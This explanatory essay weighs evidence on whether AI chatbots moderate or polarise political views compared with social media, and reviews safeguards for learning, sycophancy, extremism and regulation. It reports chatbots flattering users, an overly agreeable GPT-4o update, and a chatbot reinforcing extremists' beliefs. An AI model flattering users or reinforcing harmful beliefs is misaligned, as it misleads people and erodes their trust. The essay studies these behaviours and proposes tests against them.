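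To test this, Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, had chatbots discuss politics with simulated users, AI models playing the part of people. According to the news site Hvylya, the test covered 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. Half the simulated users had political views based on real people's answers, and the other half had no political background. Burn-Murdoch also used polling on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer to make the mix of users realistic.

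All the chatbots he reports on nudged people away from the extremes. Grok nudged them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. The result held even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics and could have flattered them.

A chatbot can move most people to the left and still make the far left more moderate. Suppose opinions run from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), a chatbot's answers average −0.25, and everyone moves a fifth of the way towards them. Someone at 2 moves to 1.55, someone at 0 moves to −0.05 and someone at −2 moves to −1.65. Everyone who started to the right of −0.25 has moved left, and the people at both extremes are closer to the centre.

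The philosopher Dan Williams offered an explanation for such a pattern earlier that month in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes its central claim that social media shifted influence from experts to the public and that language models are shifting it back. Williams argues that AI companies want to sell expert-level intelligence to everyone, and that partisan or false answers would make the product worse and could damage the company's reputation or get it sued. Chatbots are also polite, and unlike newspapers, they can respond to each sceptic's doubts.

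Williams has also argued that social media is not the main cause of America's divisions, which is compatible with his new essay. There he says that social media helps populists by letting voters hear popular views that elites had kept out of the media, not by brainwashing anyone with fake news. But if social media caused only a small part of the division, reversing its effects would not reduce the division much.

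He calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own use of chatbots, according to Hvylya. Experiments offer some support for the mechanism. A chatbot used by Costello and colleagues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by answering the evidence each person gave, although the researchers had instructed it to do so.

### What simulated users cannot show

Burn-Murdoch's test shows what chatbots say to people with different views, but not how people respond. In UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch criticises how Burn-Murdoch filled this gap. According to Rosen-Birch, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80%) and the chatbot's position (20%). Burn-Murdoch justified the weights by citing Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, in which the researchers told many of the chatbots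 to persuade people.

If that account is right, much of the moderation follows from the arithmetic. Suppose the chatbot's position is *a* + *bu*, where *u* is the user's starting position, *a* is the chatbot's own lean and *b* is how far it adapts to the user. The user's final position is then

0.8u + 0.2(a + bu) = (0.8 + 0.2b)u + 0.2a.

If a chatbot tells everyone the same thing, *b* is 0 and the spread of opinion must fall by 20%. If *b* is 0.5, the spread falls by 10%. It grows only if *b* is greater than 1, which means that the chatbot's replies differ more than its users' opinions do. The test can therefore show whether chatbots are less extreme than hardliners, and apparently they are, but the size of the effect on people comes from the assumed 20%.

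Real people may not all give a chatbot the same weight. If only moderates listened to it, they would move closer together while hardliners stayed where they were. Simulated users also may not behave like the people they represent, because AI models tend to be agreeable and favour consensus. But UnHerd wrongly accuses Burn-Murdoch of completely ignoring sycophancy, which he tested for by letting the chatbots know users' politics.

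Experiments with people partly support his conclusion. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment brought people closer together, but on everyday decisions rather than party politics. Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes. These results don't suggest that ordinary chatbots are making political views more extreme, but they don't show that chatbots are making them more moderate either.

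### Who decides what counts as moderate?

Some critics accept that chatbots pull people towards experts but doubt that this is good. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, jokes that AI might really repair the harm social media did to journalists and commentators. Its serious point is that people who gain from deference to elites have a reason to call that deference moderation.

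This objection is stronger on questions of value than on questions of fact. Experts know more than most people about whether a vaccine works, but they have no special authority on how much a country should value national traditions or equality. A chatbot that treats their preferences on those questions as the sensible middle is taking sides. The middle can also be wrong, as it once was about votes for women. Williams himself warns that experts make mistakes and that less variety in people's views could be dangerous.

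Another objection, made by Roper, is that society has exchanged one set of media owners for another with even less interest in holding the powerful to account. An owner can change a chatbot's slant, as xAI did when it rewrote Grok's instructions in July 2025, but owners don't have complete control over it. In a Washington Post test described by The Decoder, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, yet still gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, which the social network Gab promotes as conservative, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

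One likely reason is that Grok learned from much the same text as its rivals, or even from their output. Burn-Murdoch placed Grok on the centre-right, so the two tests also show that a model's measured slant depends heavily on the questions and the version tested. A model that leans left on ordinary policy questions can still be dangerous, since Arya also reinforced the harmful beliefs of analysts posing as extremists.

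Users may also choose chatbots that agree with them. Some people would welcome chatbots with different politics because no company would then seem to dictate values to everyone, as a researcher quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business puts it. But progressives and conservatives might move apart if each group chose its own chatbot.

That depends on how extreme the chatbots are. Suppose progressives average −1.5 on the same scale and conservatives 1.5, a gap of 3, and everyone again moves a fifth of the way towards their chatbot.

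| Chatbots that people use | Progressives end at | Conservatives end at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one chatbot at 0 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Each side uses its own, at −0.5 and 0.5 | −1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Each side uses its own, at −2.5 and 2.5 | −1.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

If people with different politics use separate chatbots, the moderating effect weakens, but it doesn't reverse unless a chatbot is more extreme than its own users. The large commercial models don't seem to be more extreme than their users, at least when those users are hardliners. A chatbot built for a political movement might be, and the people most likely to choose it already agree with it.

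### More certain, or better informed?

In the survey behind the Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, people were more likely to say that chatbots had made them more certain of beliefs important to them than to say this of social media.

| Reported effect | AI chatbots | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| More certain | 44.5% | 38.5% |
| Less certain | 4.8% | 13.9% |

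The difference is larger for doubt, which people reported almost three times as often for social media as for AI chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project attributes this to chatbots' sycophancy. That would fit the experiments in which people became more certain after chatbots validated their views, but the survey can't establish that sycophancy is the cause.

People can become more certain because they have learned something, as seems to have happened in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. They can also come to doubt correct beliefs, for example after seeing a feed full of false claims about vaccines. People probably bring different questions to chatbots and social media, and may not know what changed their minds. Separating these explanations would have required asking the survey's respondents which of their beliefs had changed, and checking whether those beliefs were true.

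The organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in two groups and describes the sample as only "semi-representative" of the world. The published figures compare two technologies, not light and heavy users, so they don't support the claim in Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* that people become more certain the more they talk to AI. In the same survey, 77.4% of people said they want AI to offer other viewpoints or corrections when users discuss inaccurate claims, though they may still prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

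### When chatbots write the posts

People now use chatbots to write on social media, so the effects of the two can mix. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied millions of comments posted in Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They scored each comment's slant by comparing its words and phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021.

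After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The change was equivalent to moving the median user on each side into the most extreme 30% of that side. But average toxicity, a measure of rude and abusive language, fell by the equivalent of moving a median comment to near the mildest 20%.

The researchers attribute the wider divide to sycophancy. They couldn't observe who used ChatGPT, so they estimated it from features such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. Comments that looked AI-assisted were more likely to echo the post they were answering. This made replies to the user's own side more partisan and replies to the other side more conciliatory, but the first effect was much stronger. The divide grew mainly among people who commented rarely, who also showed the clearest signs of using AI. Hostility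 fell more widely, including in comments that seemed written without AI.

The evidence that ChatGPT caused these changes is suggestive. ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group of Reddit users without access to it. It was also released three weeks after the US midterm elections, but Wang and colleagues ran several tests that count against the elections and general trends on the platform as explanations. The fall in hostility among human writers is harder to attribute to ChatGPT. Politer AI comments may have made people less hostile, but stricter moderation or the departure of a few abusive users could have had the same effect.

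The measure of slant is also indirect. A chatbot that turns "they're robbing us" into a paragraph of standard party phrases could make a comment look more partisan even if the writer's opinion had not changed. The study is therefore better evidence of what people read on Reddit than of what they believe. It also shows how a chatbot can affect people who never use one but read comments written with its help, which an experiment on private conversations would miss.

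The mixing goes beyond comments and X's use of Grok to rank posts. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to target advertisements. Google has tested using AI to rewrite news headlines, according to Roper. People may not notice or choose such changes, so surveys of chatbot use will underestimate how much AI affects the political information they get.

### The effects side by side

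The table brings together the main experiments on both technologies. SD stands for standard deviation.

| What the researchers tested | Study | People | Duration | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less like-minded content on Facebook | Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | Three months | Affective polarisation and ideological extremity | None detected |
| Leaving Facebook | Allcott and colleagues | 19,857 | Six weeks | Affective polarisation | Close to zero |
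| Switching on X's algorithm | Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 | About seven weeks | Political opinions | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| About 91% fewer hostile posts on X | Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 in the whole trial | One week | Warmth towards the other party | 2.1 points out of 100 warmer |
| Ordinary AI summary of history | Shu and colleagues | 1,912 | One short text | Political opinions | 0.14 SD more liberal |
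| Ordinary chatbot | Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | Up to four minutes per decision | Gap between opposing choices | 0.22 SD narrower |
| Chatbot posing as an agreeable opponent | Kim and colleagues | 1,983 | One conversation | Gap in warmth between the parties | 5.3 points smaller |
| Chatbot told to argue back | Hruschka and Appel | 1,035 | One conversation | Attitude extremity | Lower |
| Chatbot told to persuade | Hackenburg and colleagues | Nearly 77,000 | Nine minutes on average | Agreement with the AI's side | 9.4 points out of 100 higher |
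| Chatbot told to rebut a conspiracy theory | Costello and colleagues | 2,190 | Three rounds | Belief in the theory | About 20% lower |
| Chatbot instead of a search engine | Luettgau and colleagues | 1,147 | About 18 minutes | Political knowledge | No clear difference |

Most of the results in the last column don't show that chatbots affect people more than social media does. The largest chatbot effects come from chatbots that researchers had told to change people's minds, while the Facebook trials altered or removed a product that people already used. A fair comparison with Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment would need a feed designed to change its users' minds.

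The table has no social media results to compare with the chatbot results on knowledge, conspiracy theories and everyday decisions. Even the rows measured in standard deviations aren't always comparable. Conlon and Schwardmann's 0.22 is how much the gap between two groups narrowed, while Gauthier and colleagues' 0.12 is how far the average for all participants moved in one direction.

Two pairs of studies are easier to compare. In one pair, Shu and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues both measured a shift in average political opinion, and found similar effects (0.14 and 0.12). But Shu and colleagues measured the effect of one text immediately, while Gauthier and colleagues measured the effect of about seven weeks of social media use. If the effect of the text faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, only 0.05 or 0.06 would remain after a month. Repeated chatbot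 use might make up the difference, or might add nothing.

The other two studies measured feelings about the parties on similar scales. Kim and colleagues' effect of 5.3 points is larger than Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1, but it is a change in the gap between two ratings, and the comparison group had talked to a chatbot that agreed with them. Neither study shows a lasting effect.

None of the trials in the table randomly assigned people to either a chatbot or a social media feed. Luettgau and colleagues came closest, assigning people to either a chatbot or a search engine. A direct test would ask people who follow politics to get their information from a chatbot, a feed or neither for several months, and would measure knowledge, opinions and feelings about the other party in each group. The test would need to use the chatbot with the company's own instructions unchanged. Some groups of friends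 would also have to switch together, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend for trials of social media.

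## Choosing measures that reduce the harm

No measure addresses every harm that people fear from chatbots, and most measures have drawbacks. The table lists the main options for each harm.

| Harm | Measure | Tested on | Main cost | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker reasoning | Hints instead of answers | Pupils, in exams without AI | Teachers' time | Schools, makers of tutoring software |
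| Weaker reasoning | An attempt before help | Students and other adults | Worse work when time is short | Teachers, employers, makers of tutoring software |
| Slant | Warnings, several viewpoints | Users for warnings, mostly model output for viewpoints | People may also distrust accurate answers | AI companies, public buyers |
| Sameness | More varied output, a choice of models | Almost only model output | Possibly weaker individual answers | AI companies, users |
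| Sycophancy | Changed training, tests before launch | Mostly model output | Lower user ratings | AI companies |
| Extremism | Referral to people who can help, reports to police | Not tested against violence | False alarms, loss of privacy | AI companies, schools, governments |

Overreliance is missing from the table because the best-tested remedy, payment combined with immediate feedback, is hard to reproduce outside an experiment.

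### Hints instead of answers

The best evidence on protecting pupils' skills comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a study of nearly 1,000 pupils at a secondary school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without books or laptops.

The groups differed only during practice. One had books and notes, and another also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but with instructions to give hints rather than the answer. The table shows scores out of 100, with the AI groups' scores adjusted for differences such as earlier grades.

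| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

News reports usually quote these results as gains of 48% and 127% in practice and a loss of 17% in the exam. The exam loss was 5.4 points out of 100, a small effect (Cohen's d of about 0.2). GPT Tutor prevented nearly all of it, but the pupils who used it, and more than doubled their practice scores, learned no more than pupils with a textbook.

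GPT Tutor's instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes that pupils typically make. GPT Base had no such help and was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers. Pupils who used it might therefore have done badly in the exam because it had misled them. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, found that GPT Base's errors clearly lowered practice scores but had much less effect on the matching exam questions. This suggests that copying was the main problem. Repeating the study with a current model, which would rarely get school maths wrong, could settle the question.

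The safeguard required teachers to supply solutions and common mistakes for 57 practice problems, which covered about 15% of the term's maths. Human supervision is another, more expensive option. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised an AI tutor and approved the vast majority of its messages unedited. The trial did not measure long-term learning.

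### Students can talk their way past hints

A chatbot told to withhold answers may still give them. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 students learning to write mathematical proofs at Carnegie Mellon University. Their chatbot was instructed not to give complete solutions, but when one student replied "I don't know, tell me", it supplied the next step. It also made an error in another conversation, telling a student that a method counted some possibilities twice when the method actually left some out.

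The students also had a second tool, which commented on a proof only after they had submitted their own attempt. The researchers randomly gave about half the students both tools after the first midterm exam and the rest after the second. Students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the next exam, which they took without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for earlier results. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.60 points to a gain of 0.66, so the exam result is compatible with a moderate loss, no effect or a small gain.

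Because students received both tools together, random assignment can't show which was better. Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the following exam. Use of the feedback tool had no such association. But students chose how much to use each tool, and those with less confidence in their own ability used both more. The researchers adjusted for confidence and earlier exam results, but these may not capture everything that makes a student struggle.

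Chen and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. Their data justify caution, but not a general rule against it. They propose a better test, which would randomly assign students to a chatbot that gives answers, a chatbot that gives only hints, or feedback on the students' own attempts.

### An attempt before help

Requiring an attempt first takes less work than writing hints for every problem, but it depends on people having enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people conflicting documents about a local pollution dispute and asked them to write a reasoned decision. Some had 10 minutes and others 30. Participants could use a chatbot with access to the documents for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or not at all. The essay score depended mainly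 on how many valid arguments people made.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had to wait for the chatbot did worst when they had 10 minutes. With 30 minutes, they did as well as people without a chatbot, and the two groups that had it from the start scored about a point lower. The researchers found good evidence that the effect of when people get the chatbot depends on how long they have, but none of the differences between the 30-minute groups was statistically significant on its own. People who had the chatbot for the full 30 minutes also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

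An employer with a deadline in ten minutes should therefore not make staff write a first draft without AI. A teacher with a double lesson has more reason to require one, although getting access to AI late did not lead to better essays than having no access.

Not everyone needs a safeguard. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes reading about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Some of the students could use ordinary ChatGPT. They scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test without AI straight afterwards, and were still 3.9 points ahead a week later.

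Several things could explain why these students gained and the Turkish pupils lost. Reading an explanation may be enough to learn facts about gene editing, whereas maths takes practice. The time was also nearly fixed, so students who saved effort on writing could put it into reading, whereas at home they might have stopped early. And 61% of those who used AI used it only to support their own work, mostly by asking for explanations. The 9% who only had it do the work for them submitted much better essays than the comparison group, but had no advantage a week later. This contrast is only suggestive, because the 9% were a handful of students and they chose to work this way.

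Experiments that steer people towards better habits give firmer evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the one in Turkey, and four of them raised later test scores. Three of the gains were between 0.13 and 0.22 standard deviations, and the fourth was 0.78. The methods included a tutor that withheld answers, a structured series of prompts and a requirement to take notes. Written advice on how to use AI, the cheapest method, raised scores in one experiment but not in another.

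England's Department for Education has already turned these ideas into official guidance. Its *Generative AI* (2026) sets standards for AI products used in schools and colleges. It expects products to start with hints, ask pupils for a first step, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". Products should also report to teachers how often pupils ask the AI to do the thinking for them. Genuine attempts are hard to recognise, since a pupil can type random symbols or paste in an answer from another chatbot.

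### Why pupils' own reports are not enough

Schools often judge a new tool by asking pupils whether it helped. Two small studies at the University of Tennessee show the difficulty with this. In both, students were supposed to set out their own thinking before consulting a chatbot that acted as a questioning partner.

*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) followed 14 undergraduates through a statistics course. By the end, the students felt more confident about every statistical skill on the questionnaire, but their results on a standard critical-thinking test had not clearly changed. *Fluency Without Evidence* (Zahra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two graduate courses. Among 18 students, self-rated AI literacy rose from 204 to 229 points, but the 11 students who answered three factual questions before and after the course did not improve significantly.

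The second paper overstates the contrast when it concludes that only self-reports improved while measured performance stayed flat. Its scales for critical thinking and for awareness of one's own thinking were also self-reports, and neither improved significantly. All 11 students already knew the answer to one of the three factual questions, so they could not improve on it. Neither study had a comparison group, and both were too small to rule out moderate gains.

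The larger experiments are stronger evidence against relying on self-reports. In Turkey, pupils who had used GPT Base did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. The American undergraduates who had worked without AI guessed that using it would have raised their later test score by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect.

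In the graduate courses, students ignored about a quarter of the chatbot's questions and suggestions, and some pasted in the next question from their instructor. A school that requires pupils to make an attempt first should also check a sample of chat records to see whether they do.

### Slant and sameness

Warning users about slant is the easiest measure, but it did little to protect people using biased writing assistants. A warning did weaken the chatbot's influence in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, but that chatbot was defending the consensus among economists. A general warning can make people less receptive to accurate answers, because it gives them no way to know which ones to doubt.

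Showing several viewpoints is more promising. Companies' paired-prompt tests can show that a chatbot is able to present both sides, but they don't measure whether readers take any notice. The closest evidence from users comes from an experiment by Zhi and colleagues. Among people given 30 minutes, those who used the chatbot in the last third made about as many arguments as those without it, but scored lower on a measure of one-sidedness (3.42 against 4.41). They used the chatbot after forming their own view, and it drew on documents that took different sides. However, it was not designed to present opposing viewpoints, so a direct test is still needed.

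Almost all the evidence on making output more varied comes from testing models rather than their users. When Wenger and Kenett told models to be bold and novel, the gap in variety between the models' answers and people's narrowed by only about 42%. Developers could go further by rewarding variety in training, but more unusual answers may also be worse. Nobody has shown that users' own ideas would become more varied either. Offering a choice of models should help less than one might expect, because models from different companies give similar answers.

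How people use a chatbot may matter more. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, AI access raised by 22 percentage points the share of essay text that software flagged as AI-generated, but the essays were no more alike. Their average similarity changed by only 0.003, from 0.788. Many of these students used AI to understand the subject and wrote much of the essay themselves. If that explains the result, a teacher could protect variety by having pupils write their own drafts, though the experiment did not test this.

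### Reducing sycophancy

Ordinary product tests can miss sycophancy, as OpenAI found with the overly agreeable GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI said that its tests before launch generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later said it would add such tests to its launch process and treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch.

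A useful test would compare the answers a chatbot gives to users who lean in opposite directions. Suppose a company writes 200 questions with known answers and asks each one twice, once as a user who leans towards the right answer and once as a user who leans towards a wrong one. If the chatbot is correct 95% of the time for the first user and 80% for the second, sycophancy lowers its accuracy by 15 percentage points. The company should repeat the test in long conversations and with stored information about the user, which made inappropriate agreement more common in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study.

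For questions without a correct answer, the test should count the arguments the AI gives for each side, because one-sided facts change people's views more than compliments do.

Developers can give users' ratings less weight in training, or reward answers that correct a mistaken user. They should also look at earlier stages of training, since Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their models was present before preference training began. Making a chatbot disagree by default would be a poor substitute, because people enjoy it less and it would sometimes argue with users who are right.

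People tend to rate validating replies higher, at least until the validation becomes excessive, so a company that launches whichever version users prefer will tend to choose the more validating one. It can guard against this by setting a maximum sycophancy score before it sees the ratings and rejecting any version that exceeds it, even one that users prefer. Rivals may not do the same, which is an argument for requiring all large companies to publish results from the same test.

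Making chatbots less sycophantic may benefit a typical user only slightly, because ordinary chatbots have not made political views more extreme in experiments. People who discuss one belief with a chatbot for weeks have more to gain, but no trial has tested whether a less sycophantic one helps them.

### Referral, the police and privacy

When a user expresses extreme beliefs or talks about violence, a company can have the chatbot challenge the idea, direct the user to human help, close the account or tell the police. Closing the account is the easiest option but may achieve little, because the user can open another, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

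A rule that requires imminent planning before alerting police, such as the one OpenAI applied in that case, spares many people an unnecessary police visit but can miss someone who attacks months later. Relaxing the rule would lead to more unnecessary visits, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. Software detects 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. It will flag about 10,090 people, fewer than 1% of whom are planning an attack. If human reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 80% of the real cases, the police will receive about 172 reports, 72 of them justified. The police might accept that. But employees will have read the private conversations of about 10,000 people who weren't planning an attack, including novelists, frightened teenagers and people describing violent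 thoughts to get help. If users expect this, some will stop asking for help or switch to a chatbot that nobody monitors.

Both sides of the privacy argument therefore have a point, and a company can address some of each side's concerns by setting different thresholds for different responses. If a user names a target and a date, the company could report the conversation to the police at once. If a conversation is worrying but includes no plan, the chatbot could offer a crisis line or a service that helps people leave extremist groups. The company could also publish its thresholds and the number of reports it makes, and let an outside body check a sample of its decisions.

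Schools have an advantage here because they have someone who knows the pupil. The Department for Education expects products to alert a school's safeguarding lead when a pupil's disclosure may indicate a safeguarding issue. It also expects clear privacy notices in language suited to the pupil's age. A school can count how many alerts led to useful help and how many were mistakes, though it can't measure whether they prevent violence.

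### What the law requires

Laws on social platforms mostly cover what users post and the systems that spread it, while laws on chatbots have focused on disclosure and on users at risk of self-harm. The table lists some of the main duties. Its European and American entries describe the laws as enacted, and its British entries follow the Department for Education's January 2026 account.

| Place | Chatbots | Social platforms |
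|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act requires systems to make clear that the user is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. | The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and offer a feed not based on profiling. |
| United Kingdom | The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that let users share content with one another or search live websites. | The Act requires risk assessments, action against illegal content and protection for children. |
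| United States | California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires disclosure where users could mistake the AI for a person, and a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. | Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects platforms from most liability for what users post. |

Which chatbots the law covers matters as much as what it requires of them. In the UK, a chatbot that searches the web falls under the same Act as a social platform, while one that answers only from its training may not. In the EU, the largest search engines have duties similar to those of the largest platforms, and these could extend to chatbots with a search function. American courts have not yet settled how far Section 230 protects a company from liability for text its chatbot writes.

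None of the duties in the table limits sycophancy, requires varied answers or protects users' skills. The EU's ban on manipulation could cover extreme flattery, but a regulator would have to show significant harm. American rules on ideological neutrality cover only federal purchases. The English school standards address loss of skill most directly, but they are guidance for suppliers and schools and do not cover the chatbot on a pupil's own phone.

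A regulator could start by requiring standard tests and access for researchers, since it would need the results to write sensible limits. A duty copied from social media law, such as offering a feed that isn't based on profiling, would do little to stop a chatbot from agreeing with whatever the user has just typed.

### A worked choice: an AI maths tutor

Suppose an education ministry is considering an AI maths tutor for 14-year-olds. It fears that pupils will do better homework but become worse at maths when they work without AI. The measure that targets that risk is a tutor that asks pupils to attempt a problem, then gives hints based on solutions that teachers have checked.

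The ministry should randomly assign some classes to use the tutor for a term and others to continue as before. About four weeks after the last session, both groups should take a closed-book exam without AI, with new problems of the same kind. The ministry should judge the tutor by these results rather than by homework marks or pupils' opinions, which can improve even when learning does not. It should also compare results for pupils who started with low marks or little confidence, and read a sample of conversations to see whether pupils make a real attempt.

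It needs to choose the stopping rule before it sees any results. Suppose it decides it could accept a loss of at most 3 points out of 100.

- If the whole 95% confidence interval lies below zero, the ministry stops using the tutor.
- If the interval rules out a loss of more than 3 points, schools may continue.
- If neither is true, the trial continues but no more schools join.

The results from Turkey show how this would work. For GPT Base, the interval runs from a loss of about 9.7 points to a loss of 1.1, so the ministry would stop. For GPT Tutor, it runs from a loss of 2.9 to a gain of 2.1, so schools could continue, but only just. The ministry should also stop if, after a year, exam results have not improved and teachers have saved no time, because avoiding harm alone would not justify the expense.

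A single school cannot run this trial reliably. The usual rule for the number of pupils needed in each group is 16 times the square of the spread of scores divided by the difference that matters. With the spread seen in Turkey, that is

16 × (27.7 ÷ 3)² ≈ 1,360 pupils per group.

A trial needs fewer pupils if it uses repeated exams and adjusts for earlier grades, but more if classmates are similar to one another. A head teacher with 200 pupils in the year would do better to join a larger trial than to run one alone. Until its results are available, the school can require pupils to attempt work before getting help from AI, and keep regular tests without AI, which would at least reveal a large fall in scores.
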